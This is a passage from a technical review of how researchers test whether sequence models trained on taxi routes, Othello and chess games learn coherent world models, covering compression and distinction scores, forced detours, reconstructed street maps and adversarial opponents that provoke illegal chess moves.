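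That conclusion holds for the thresholds tested, but the degree of incoherence depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.1, the network passes about one compression test in six, and at 0.0001 it passes about four in five with almost no loss of distinction. The networks trained on shortest routes do badly on distinction at every threshold, with recall never above 0.34, so the evidence that they are incoherent depends much less on the threshold.

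Vafa and colleagues also tried two rules without a fixed probability threshold. Top-$k$ accepts the $k$ most likely tokens, but no single $k$ suits a street map, because some intersections have one exit and others have four. Top-$p$ accepts the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds $p$. With $p$ at 0.999, the random-walk network had perfect distinction and a compression score of 0.73. Lowering $p$ to 0.9 reduced the compression score to 0.16. Again, no setting gave a perfect result on all three measures.

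A more basic problem is that acceptance measures what a model would do, which can differ from what the rules allow. A perfect predictor of shortest routes gives wasteful turns almost no probability. Many continuations in the true boundary are wasteful, so the model would have low distinction recall even if it represented every street correctly. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) similarly argue that training on good games gives a chess model no way to tell illegal moves from bad ones. They call the threshold "ad hoc" and propose a test without one, which looks for legal games that lead a model to choose an illegal move. The problem is smaller for models trained on random walks, because every legal turn is common in their training data.

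### What a poor score leaves open

A failed compression test shows that two sets of outputs disagree, but not why. The network may have lost track of its position before the continuation began, or it may have started in the right place and gone wrong 40 turns later. Beckmann and colleagues favour the second explanation for the Manhattan network because, in all 94 failing pairs they inspected, they could read the correct shared intersection from its activations at the end of both histories.

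The way histories are sampled can also hide errors. The two Manhattan routes in a pair have the same length, so an error that depends only on the number of turns so far affects both equally, and the compression test doesn't detect it. The routes are also random walks, which are out of distribution for a network trained on shortest routes, so its low scores reflect both the unfamiliar histories and any errors about the streets.

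Repeated measurements of the random-walk network agree fairly well. Vafa and colleagues report 0.50 in their main results and 0.46 in the threshold experiment, and Beckmann and colleagues got 0.524 with the original code. Measurements of a newer network agree less well. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports 0.71 for a transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state, while Beckmann and colleagues measured 0.556 on a network of this type released by the same team. A difference that large is a reason to be careful when comparing scores from different groups.

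One response is to apply the same comparison inside the network, as *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) does for transformers that write out intermediate steps. It compares the sets of neurons that are active after two prompts. Compression is the number of neurons active in both cases divided by the number active in either, and distinction is 1 minus that fraction. This version can locate a difference more precisely, but it doesn't measure whether the outputs differ, since two prompts could activate different neurons and still lead to identical outputs.

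### Worlds without a convenient automaton

Computing the original scores requires a complete and correct automaton, which is available for games and street maps but not for most of the domains where people hope to use generative models. Vafa and colleagues suspect that the ideas extend further, and later researchers have relaxed different parts of the method.

*Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models* (Laufer and Kleinberg, 2025) keeps the automaton but replaces the yes-or-no decision with a measure of degree. A model $(\epsilon,\delta)$-matches an automaton if its behaviour diverges by at most $\epsilon$ after histories with the same state, and by at least $\delta$ after histories with different states. The second condition applies to the probabilities the model gives to continuations that the automaton treats differently. Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerance for disagreement, not a minimum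 probability for a token. Laufer and Kleinberg use what they call Myhill-Nerode divergence to measure how well a model separates valid from invalid continuations, and they test it on transformers trained on artificial languages. A graded measure can treat the difference between 0.011 and 0.009 as small, as it should. Someone still has to decide how much divergence is acceptable, but that choice is now explicit. The paper also discusses extensions to languages that no finite automaton can describe.

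Chatbot providers may not reveal token probabilities, so Vafa and colleagues tested chatbots with a puzzle about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that remain possible. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3, A is in seat 1" leave the same single arrangement, so any further statement is consistent with both or with neither. The researchers gave a model each description in turn and asked whether a further statement was possible. This method needs no probability threshold, but each answer requires a separate query with its own written reasoning. Because of the expense, they used only five further statements per compression test and did not measure distinction precision.

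In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to write down the chess position that results from a list of moves. They then compare the written board with the true one by checking which move sequences are legal on each. Precision is the chance that a random sequence of $m$ moves that is legal on the written board is also legal on the true board. Recall is the chance that a random sequence that is legal on the true board is also legal on the written board. These measures catch errors that a count of correct squares would understate. For example, a board that is missing only a king has more than 98% of its squares right, but no sensible game can continue from it.

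Few long sequences stay legal on both boards, so the number of samples needed for a direct estimate grows exponentially with $m$. Harang and colleagues instead estimate the share of sequences that stay legal on both boards at each step and multiply these shares, so the number of samples needed grows roughly with $m^2$. With four-move sequences, the precision of OpenAI's GPT-4o was about 0.6 after short openings and got worse as games got longer. In the lowest-scoring group, it was 0.015. The method doesn't need a threshold or a list of states, but it needs rules that a computer can run. It tests the board that a model writes when asked, which may differ from whatever the model uses to produce a move.

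Another approach is to extract an automaton from the model. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, extend Myhill and Nerode's grouping of histories to language models, using probabilities instead of legality. Their algorithm queries a model and builds an automaton from the grouping, if a finite one exists. Extraction can take too much computation to be practical. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* proves that no method can identify an automaton exactly in polynomial time if it can query only whether whole sequences are acceptable. Extraction would show a model's implicit world without requiring a true automaton for comparison, but it can't show whether that world is correct.

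Open-ended requests may have no rules to run. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, apply the same two-part logic to what a user wants. Prompts should produce the same distribution of answers when they share an intent and different distributions when they don't. To get several wordings of one request, they translate it through a series of languages and back into English. They then divide the variation in a model's answers into a share due to intent, a share due to wording and a remainder that persists when the prompt stays the same.

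Their test doesn't use correct answers, so it cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. A model that learned about the economy from data up to 2020 might give the same wrong description of 2023 however the user words the question, and it would still pass. The method also depends on a judgement that two prompts ask for the same thing, whereas an automaton would determine this exactly.

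## What happened when a model with near-perfect directions met detours?

Manhattan's streets form a publicly known finite automaton, so Vafa and colleagues could compute all of their scores there. They could also draw the street map implied by a model's directions, compare it with the real one by eye, and force the model off its route to see whether it recovered.

### The training routes

The city in the experiment has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a "street" is one block in one direction of travel. Each intersection has at most one exit in each of eight compass directions, and typically two exits in total. Each training sequence consists of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end-of-ride marker.

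New York's taxi commission had released the pickup and drop-off points of rides from early 2014, but the records did not include the streets the drivers took. Vafa and colleagues therefore had to construct the routes, and they did it in three ways:

- Shortest paths. A standard algorithm found the shortest route between each pickup and drop-off.
- Noisy shortest paths. To imitate traffic, the researchers added a random extra length to every street, equal on average to the street's own length, and found the shortest routes again. They did this with 50 different sets of extra lengths.
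- Random walks. These ignore the taxi records. Each walk starts at a random intersection and takes between 3 and 100 random legal turns, and the place where it stops becomes the "destination".

They trained two sizes of transformer on each set, both with the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2, and kept whichever did better on held-out routes.

| Training set | Routes | Tokens | Tokens per route | Network kept | Passes through the data |
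|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 41 | 89 million parameters | until it overfitted |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 55 | 1.5 billion parameters | 5 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 52 | 1.5 billion parameters | 1 |

The random-walk network did much better than the other two. But it is also about 17 times the size of the shortest-path network and had about 40 times as much distinct data, so comparing those two can't show which difference mattered. The noisy-path network is as large as the random-walk network and, counting repeats, trained on more tokens (8.4 billion, against the random-walk network's 4.7 billion). It still did about as badly as the shortest-path network, which suggests that the kind of route matters more than the size of the network or the amount of data.

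### Old tests and new scores

All three networks did well at the task they were trained for. Vafa and colleagues gave them origins and destinations that had not appeared together in training, and had them always choose the most likely next turn. Between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. For the noisy-path network, 94% of routes were the shortest under one of the 50 sets of street lengths.

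The networks also did well on the two tests that earlier researchers had used, the next-token test and a linear probe for the current intersection, applied to the network's last layer. The compression and distinction scores, computed with an acceptance threshold of 0.01, were a different matter:

| Network | Next-token test | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
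|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect next-token scores are rounded, since every network made a few mistakes. They are still more impressive than the same score would be in cumulative Connect-4, where a model can do as well while ignoring the board. A typical Manhattan intersection has exits in only two of the eight directions, so a random direction would be legal only about a quarter of the time. The networks must have learned a good deal about the streets to score this well.

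But the networks had not learned to treat equivalent situations alike. The shortest-path network passed only one in ten of the compression tests, which check for this, and recognised only a fifth of the short continuations that separate different states. The random-walk network recognised nearly all of these continuations but failed half of the compression tests.

Vafa and colleagues found that the shortest-path network did worse on the compression test at intersections with more two-way streets, but they don't explain why. More two-way streets usually mean more possible continuations, which give two sets of predictions more chances to disagree, so the pattern may partly reflect how the test works.

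The low scores recurred in a separate training run. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained a new network of the smaller size on the shortest-path data, as a baseline for a different training method. The network scored 0.108 on compression, 0.357 on distinction precision and 0.210 on distinction recall, all very close to the original results.

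The random-walk results are less settled. An earlier version of Vafa and colleagues' paper reported a compression score of 0.68 for that network instead of 0.50. The network was also trained on its data only once, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that one pass is not enough for performance to level off. An ordinary transformer that paper trained on the same walks for six passes reached 0.65. Some of the incoherence in the original network may therefore come from stopping early. Even after six passes, though, the transformer failed about a third of the compression tests while its next-token score was 100%.

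### Drawing the implied map

A compression score doesn't show what a network's errors look like. To make them visible, Vafa and colleagues wrote an algorithm that tries to draw one street map consistent with all of a network's routes. It starts with the real intersections in their real places and no streets. It then reads the routes one at a time, starting each at its origin, and for every direction in the route it does the following:

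1. If the map already has a street leaving the current intersection in that direction, follow it.
2. If not, and the intersection already has the maximum number of exits, give up on the route.
3. If the real city has a street leaving in that direction, add it to the map and follow it.
4. Otherwise, invent a street. Consider every intersection within a set distance as its far end, and choose the one that lets the route continue for the most steps before it needs another invention.

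A route also fails if it stops anywhere except its destination. For the main maps, the limits were four exits per intersection, the most any real intersection has, and half a mile in length for each street.

Suppose a network's route goes east from an intersection with no street to the east, and then north twice. The algorithm tries each intersection within half a mile as the end of a new "east" street. If the rest of the route works best from an intersection one block to the west, the algorithm draws a street that leaves heading east and curls back to reach it. If the best match is six blocks away, the new street passes over everything in between. The algorithm uses real streets whenever it can, which favours the network. Routes without errors would reproduce part of the true map with no false streets.

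Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations and had each network generate a route for each pair. The map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained many flyovers and streets with physically impossible orientations, such as one labelled northwest that ran east. With the standard limits on exits per intersection and street length, the reconstruction algorithm failed on 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. Allowing eight exits per intersection and streets of up to a mile reduced that number to 1,323, but the map remained incoherent.

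The researchers tested whether occasional errors in the directions could explain the messy map. They took valid routes and changed one direction in 20% of them, the same share that the random-walk network got wrong. The map drawn from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the network's map was.

The corrupted routes may have been at an even greater disadvantage in this comparison than they appear. When Beckmann and colleagues examined the same network on this test, they found that 81% of its routes reached the destination and only 8.5% included an illegal turn. More than half of the failed routes were therefore legal but did not arrive, often because the network wandered until it ran out of moves. By that count, the corrupted set contained roughly twice as many routes with a false direction as the network's set, and it still gave the better map.

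This is probably because the algorithm can easily accommodate an isolated mistake. If one label in a correct route is wrong, the algorithm can invent a street to the correct next intersection, and the rest of the route then works. On the map, that street lies along a real one. The network's mistakes didn't fit the real streets as well, which is good evidence that random labelling errors don't explain them. The network could still have the right map but lose track of its position and continue from the wrong intersection, as Beckmann and colleagues later concluded after studying the network's internals.

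The trips used for the map were also unusual for the network. A random walk often ends close to where it began, and Beckmann and colleagues calculate that the destination in a typical training ride was 9 moves from the origin. In the map test it was typically 32. Across the three networks, the share of valid routes fell from over 95% on ordinary test trips to between 65% and 80% on the map trips. Vafa and colleagues therefore drew more maps, each from 50,000 routes, using trips sampled in the same way as the training data. More than 95% of these routes were valid, but the maps were still incoherent.

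The maps exaggerate how often the networks went wrong. An invented street appears on the map even if only one route in thousands used it, and it looks as prominent as a street that the network used correctly hundreds of times. A map made from more routes will therefore usually look worse. The maps are better evidence that the errors don't fit together into any plausible city than they are of how common the errors are.

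### Forcing detours

The detour test measures what the incoherence costs in practice. A network generates a route turn by turn, always choosing the most likely one. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replace its choice with a different legal turn, and the network has to continue from there. A random detour is a legal turn picked at random, and an adversarial detour is the legal turn that the network considers least likely. The researchers allowed only detours that left the destination reachable within the 100-move limit. These are the shares of routes that were valid:

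| Training set | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
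| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

A program with the true street map would score 1.00 in every column. The standard errors, up to 0.05, imply that each entry is based on about 100 routes, so small differences, such as 0.69 against 0.66, could be due to chance, but the large ones are too big for that. Zhong and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with their retrained shortest-path network and also got 0.69 at a 1% detour rate, down from 0.99 with no detours.

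Vafa and colleagues don't report how much damage a single detour does, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The average shortest-path sequence has 41 tokens. Three of these are the origin, the destination and the end marker, which leaves 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, the share of rides with at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{38} \approx 0.32.$$

The share of valid routes fell by 0.30, almost as much, so a single detour seems to be enough to make the great majority of routes invalid. The estimate treats all rides as equally long and ignores any extra turns that a detour adds. At a 10% detour rate, a ride of 38 turns would have only about a 2% chance of avoiding detours, yet 8% of routes were valid. Some routes may have stayed valid despite a detour, but short rides probably account for much of the difference, since a ride of 10 turns has a 35% chance of avoiding detours.

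MIT's news report on the work, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), quotes Vafa as saying that accuracy fell to 67% when the researchers closed 1% of the streets. The 67% matches an earlier version of the paper, but the test overrides individual turns rather than closing streets, so the network can use the same street a moment later. A real closure would be harder to deal with, because the network would have to avoid the street for the rest of the ride.

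The shortest-path network's trouble with detours isn't surprising, because a shortest route never includes a wasteful turn, so a ride with a detour is usually unlike anything in the training data. The network had no examples of recovering from a mistake, and its failure shows only that it didn't use what it had learned about the streets to work out how to recover. That is still a serious failure if the network is meant to replace a street survey. The noisy routes didn't help, even though they included many ways to make the same trip. Each was still efficient under some set of street lengths.

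Pointless turns are normal for the random-walk network. It succeeded 97% of the time with detours at half of all steps, so MIT's statement that detours "caused all the navigation models to fail" is too strong. It did fail often when detours came at 75% of steps, and more often when they were adversarial. Beckmann and colleagues reran the adversarial version at 75% and got success rates of 0%, 0.2% and 63% for the three networks, against 0%, 0% and 51% in the original. Longer training helps with detours too. The six-pass transformer in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* produced valid routes 85% of the time with random detours at 75% of steps, compared with 74% for the original network.

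Vafa and colleagues point out that the network with the best compression and distinction scores also handled detours best, and they take this as support for the scores. It is some support, because the next-token test can't separate the three networks at all. But three networks are very few, and the scores don't predict robustness in any detail. The random-walk network failed half of its compression tests, for a score of 0.50, yet it lost almost nothing when half of its turns were random, so a network with that score can evidently be dependable under all but extreme conditions. Another network, with a distinction recall of 0.20, could hardly handle a single detour.

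### The same tests on Othello

The researchers also ran their tests on chatbots solving logic puzzles, where scores were again poor, and on two networks that predict moves in the board game Othello. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can change many squares, so the current board isn't obvious from a list of moves.

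Both networks came from *Emergent World Representations* (2022). One had trained on championship tournament games and the other on synthetic games of random legal moves. On held-out games, the synthetic-game network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship network's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain the good results, because another network in the paper, trained on 20 million games that included none of the test sequences, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

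Vafa and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two networks:

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The championship network failed practically every compression test. The test boards came from random games, which are very different from tournament play, so the score partly reflects unfamiliar positions. The network can also reject a legal move only because a champion would never play it.

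The detour test avoids the second of these problems, because it counts only illegal moves as failures. The researchers replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones and measured the share of games that stayed legal:

| Network | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | Random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Synthetic games | Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
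| Championship games | Adversarial | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic games | Adversarial | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The championship network's perfect score without detours is surprising given its error rate of 5% per move on real games. At that rate, only about one 60-move game in 25 would be free of errors. The network probably did better here because always playing the move it ranked highest kept it in positions where it predicts well. If every game starts from the opening position, it will play the same game each time. A 1% detour rate would affect about 45% of 60-move games, and about a third of the championship network's games failed, so a single unexpected move usually led to an illegal one later.

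The next-token test had already found a large difference between the two Othello networks, since one made an illegal prediction 1 time in 20 and the other 1 time in 10,000. Vafa and colleagues understate this difference when they write that the older tests show the networks performing similarly. But the next-token test could not show how completely the championship network would fail once play left its usual paths.

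In both domains, the networks trained on random sequences did far better than those trained on purposeful ones. Vafa, quoted by MIT, suggests that random play exposes a network to the bad moves that champions avoid. The synthetic-game network scored nearly perfectly on every measure, but the random-walk network in Manhattan, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 91 million routes, still failed half of its compression tests.

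## Can a model that seems to know chess be made to break the rules?

Balogh and Jelasity built a chess opponent that searches for a model's mistakes, whereas forced detours only test how a model handles unusual events. The opponent plays against a network trained on lists of moves. It makes only legal moves, choosing each one to push the network towards an illegal reply. One network's moves were legal 99.86% of the time on ordinary test games, but it made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this opponent.

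### Soundness

A model is sound if it never continues a legal sequence with an illegal step. Write $W(s)$ for the set of legal next moves after a history $s$, and $\hat{a}(s)$ for the move that the model chooses. The model is sound if

$$\hat{a}(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal history $s$ after which at least one legal move exists. The condition covers every legal history, however strange, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. It needs no acceptance threshold and doesn't require the world to be a finite automaton.

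A model must be sound to have recovered the true world, but soundness isn't enough, because the model must also allow every legal continuation. For example, the predictor that ignored the history on the line and always ranked "stay" first is sound, even though it has a poor world model.

Balogh and Jelasity chose the weaker demand because of two theorems about learning from examples. E. Mark Gold proved the first in 1967, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) prove it again with sets of numbers in *Language Generation in the Limit*. In a simplified version, an adversary picks either the set of all integers or all integers from some starting point upwards. It shows the learner the set's members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. The learner guesses the set after each number, and succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

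The adversary begins with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the set is "0 and up", a successful learner must eventually guess that. As soon as it does, the adversary shows −1 and then continues upwards from where it stopped, until the learner guesses "−1 and up". Then it shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the true set is all the integers, and the learner has been wrong infinitely many times. No learner can therefore succeed on every set in this list.

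Learning the set is difficult because the learner sees only its members, so it never sees evidence that a guess is too large. Chess records also contain no examples of illegal moves. Gold's theorem covers the languages that finite automata produce, but it concerns a learner that must be able to learn every language on an infinite list. It therefore doesn't prove that a network can't learn the rules of chess exactly. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that with a finite list of candidates, a learner can always identify the right one eventually, although no fixed number of examples guarantees it.

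Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own theorem is about a learner that only has to produce new members of the set. In the example, the learner can add one to the largest number seen so far, which is always right, without finding out where the set begins. They prove that a learner can produce new members in the limit for any list of infinite languages whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner rules out candidates that conflict with the examples. It then keeps a surviving candidate only if every surviving candidate earlier in the list contains it, so the ones it keeps fit inside one another. After enough examples, the true language is permanently among them and every later one lies inside it, so the learner can safely take its output from the last one it has reached. Because it avoids mistakes this way, it may end up producing only a narrow part of the language.

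A chess model has a harder task, because it must continue whatever legal history it receives. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, provided every candidate language has arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. They can drop that condition for a learner that can also check whether a finite automaton's language contains a given candidate language. Soundness is therefore possible in principle, but the theorems don't cover how many games a learner would need or what a transformer will learn from them.

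### Five opponents

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers with the GPT-2 architecture and 86 million parameters, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games that the chess engine Stockfish played against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No game was longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

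The first objective was next-token prediction, where the tokens are the squares a piece leaves and reaches. The second trained the network to give every legal token equal probability, instead of predicting a single correct one, so that it would not confuse illegal moves with legal but bad ones. The last two added a linear probe to each of these and also trained the network to predict the board.

For each network, the researchers took 1,000 ten-move openings from its own training data. An opponent then played White and the network played Black, always choosing its most likely token. The opponents differed only in how they chose among White's legal moves:

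- The illegal-reply opponent tries every legal move $a$ and checks the network's predictions after each. It plays the move that maximises $\max_{b \notin W(sa)} m(b \mid sa)$, the probability of the likeliest illegal reply. If that probability is 2% after one move and 30% after another, it plays the second.
- The probe opponent plays the move that causes the largest error in the board read by a linear probe.
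- The least-likely opponent plays the move to which the network gives the lowest probability, as in the adversarial detours.
- The random opponent plays any legal move.
- The friendly opponent plays the legal move that the network itself considers most likely.

The table gives the share of games in which the network broke the rules, for four of the networks trained on next-token prediction. The second column gives the share of moves that were legal in 10,000 ordinary test games.

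| Training games | Legal moves | Illegal-reply | Probe | Least-likely | Random | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | over 99% | 89% | 95% | 95% | 42% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | over 99% | 78% | 84% | 85% | 41% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 97% | 54% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 38% | 6% | 7% | 11% | 29% |

Every network trained on one of the three largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on test games, but none was sound. Training on more games made the networks harder to force into illegal moves, but their test-game scores were a poor guide to how vulnerable they remained.

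The network's usual error rate can't explain the 97%. Its games against the illegal-reply opponent lasted about 52 moves after the opening, and it made about 26 of them. With a 0.14% chance of an error on each move, fewer than 4% of games would contain one. The opponent found positions where the network was much less reliable than usual. It needs the rules of chess and the network's probabilities to do this, so its success rate doesn't show how often the network would fail against a normal player.

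The 97% also includes two kinds of failure. The network made an illegal move in about 45% of games and wrongly predicted that the game was over in about 50%. Both break the rules, and none of the random games in its training data stopped early. But saying that the network was forced into an illegal move in 97% of games would roughly double the actual rate.

False endings are harder to interpret in the network trained on human games. About 70% of its training games ended early, mostly because a player resigned or both agreed to a draw. In 21% of its games against the friendly opponent, it failed by ending the game too soon. A human in the same position might well have resigned, so the network may have been imitating people correctly. This probably explains why the friendly opponent, oddly, beat it more often than the random one did.

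Balogh and Jelasity say the main limitation of their work is its reliance on one architecture. They partly address this in an appendix by repeating the tests on 24 networks with Meta's LLaMA architecture. The illegal-reply opponent beat the next-token version in 98% of games when the network was trained on 10 million random games, and in 66% when it was trained on human games. LLaMA networks are also transformers, and these were the same size as the others, so the results may not extend to much larger networks or to different designs. Balogh and Jelasity have released their code, data and models, but no outside group appears to have replicated the attacks yet.

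### Why human games gave a false sense of security

The network trained on human games lost 38% of its games to the illegal-reply opponent, the best of the four results in the table. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it did well because the positions it faced resembled its training data. It had learned to predict good moves, so it put most of its probability on a few of them, and its replies tended to bring the game back to positions like those it was trained on.

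They tested this by starting games with random legal moves that did not occur in the training data. The illegal-reply opponent then won 67% of games after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60, which is 48 percentage points more than with ordinary openings. The random opponent's success rate rose from 11% to 50%.

The ordinary openings had only ten moves, so the random ones were longer as well as less familiar. Length alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because a normal game against the random opponent also gets past 20 moves, usually without an illegal reply. A control with 60 human moves would have shown how much each contributed.

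Even after 60 random moves, the network trained on human games did somewhat better against the illegal-reply opponent than the network trained on 10 million random games did after familiar openings. This is surprising because random training data gave much better results in Othello and Manhattan. But the two chess networks also differ in the amount of training data, and half of the random-game network's failures were false endings, so the comparison doesn't show that human games teach the rules better. The random-game networks came closer to the full set of legal moves when the researchers counted every move with a probability of at least 1%, and a network can make fewer illegal choices simply by giving that much probability to fewer moves.

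The success rate also depends on how the network chooses its moves. With ordinary openings, the illegal-reply opponent succeeded 38% of the time when the human-game network always took its likeliest token. That rose to 65% when the researchers let the network choose at random among its four likeliest tokens, weighted by probability, because it then played some illegal moves that ranked just below its top choice.

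### Past move 150

Many of the networks suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum in the training data. The effect was strongest in networks trained to give every legal token an equal probability. When a network was trained this way on human games, 99.98% of its moves on the test games were legal, but the random opponent beat it 91% of the time, compared with 11% for the network trained to predict the next token.

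Despite these higher overall failure rates, Balogh and Jelasity see the objective as a better way to teach the rules, because the network trained with it played legally for much longer before failing. Its games lasted 132 moves on average after the ten-move opening, compared with 50 for the next-token network. Ordinary illegal moves and false endings account for only 17 of the 91 percentage points, and the timing suggests that most of the other failures came when games passed the training length.

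They also take the collapse as evidence that the networks don't represent the board in a way that is independent of game length. But the way GPT-2 encodes sequence order may be enough to explain the collapse. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each place in a sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for places that no training game reaches. A network could track the board perfectly and still fail when it has to use these untrained vectors. LLaMA instead encodes the distances between tokens, and some of the LLaMA networks kept making legal moves after move 150. They still failed more often around that point, so the GPT-2 vectors are not the whole explanation.

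### A readable board that doesn't prevent illegal moves

The probe opponent was based on the idea that if the network uses an internal board to choose moves, disrupting that board should produce illegal moves. The opponent did cause the probe to make more errors, but this did not reliably lead to illegal moves. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the probe opponent won 54% of the time, while random play won 67%.

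Training the network directly on the board state didn't help either. In the same network, a probe added after training identified 96% of squares correctly, and training the probe and the network together raised this to nearly 100%. The opponent that tries to provoke illegal replies still won about 97% of games.

The researchers then checked whether the illegal moves that the probe opponent provoked would have been legal on the board the probe read. For the 10-million-game network with a separately trained probe, only 14% of them would have been. With joint training, the figure was 5%. In most cases, then, the network's activations contained enough information to rule out the move it made.

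Finally, Balogh and Jelasity compared two gradients at the network's last layer, one for the error in predicting the next token and one for the error in predicting the board. Each gradient is the direction in which changing the activations would increase that error fastest. If both predictions relied on the same features, the two directions should overlap. In all 24 networks, they were nearly perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine distance between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means perpendicular.

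From these results, Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the extracted boards play no causal role in most of the networks' predictions. The evidence strongly suggests that the last-layer probe and the move predictor work largely independently, but it doesn't rule out an internal board that affects the predictions. The last layer has 768 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular anyway. A network could also work out the board in a middle layer, use it to choose a move, and pass on the choice in a different form. To find out, researchers would have to change the board inside the network and watch the next move, which these tests did not include.

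### Losing the board or misapplying the rules

A model can make an illegal move because it tracks the pieces' positions incorrectly or because it has learned the rules for moving them incorrectly. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors by type. One of the most common was trying to move a piece that was on the board but couldn't legally move, for example because it was blocked or because the king was in check. Either problem could cause this error. Networks trained on random games had the most trouble with king moves, while the next-token networks trained on large sets of Stockfish or human games had the most trouble with pawn moves.

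Other chess experiments separate the two problems better. Walker and Lyons (*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, 2026) trained networks on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move, including details such as castling rights. A position counted as correct only if all 75 of its parts were right. The largest networks, with about 40 million parameters, got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions right in new human games and 96.6% to 99.0% in random games of the same lengths. In full-length random games, which run longer, the best got about 80% and the worst 61%.

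Unlike the next-token networks, these networks received the correct board as a training target at every move, but they still lost track of the board in unfamiliar games. Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, which update a running summary after each move instead of looking back over the whole game. The recurrent networks were much better at small sizes. On human games, the difference had almost disappeared by about 18 million parameters, but on random games the designs still differed at the largest size. Tests on familiar games therefore become less informative as networks grow.

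A network that is given the current board position doesn't have to track the pieces from move to move. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move from a written description of each position. They removed positions with extra pieces of one type, such as three white queens, from about 528 million training examples. On new positions of this kind, 97.2% of the model's moves were legal. In invented positions with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal, though its moves there were usually poor.

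This is good evidence that a transformer can apply the rules for moving pieces well outside its training data, and that tracking the board accounts for much of the difficulty in the other experiments. It is not evidence that the model is sound, because Mészáros and colleagues measured average legality on a single move, without an opponent looking for mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity's network could still be made to play illegal moves despite an average legality of 99.86%.

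Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, examined how networks learn the rule that a player in check must deal with the check. They trained networks on games in which no check ever occurs, then tested them on pairs of positions with the same two king moves, where a different one of the two is legal in each position. A network that ignored the board would never prefer the legal move in both positions. The smallest network preferred both legal moves in 65% of pairs and the largest, with 163 million parameters, in 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for networks with normal training. Kings in the games without checks never step onto an attacked square, and the networks evidently made some use of this.

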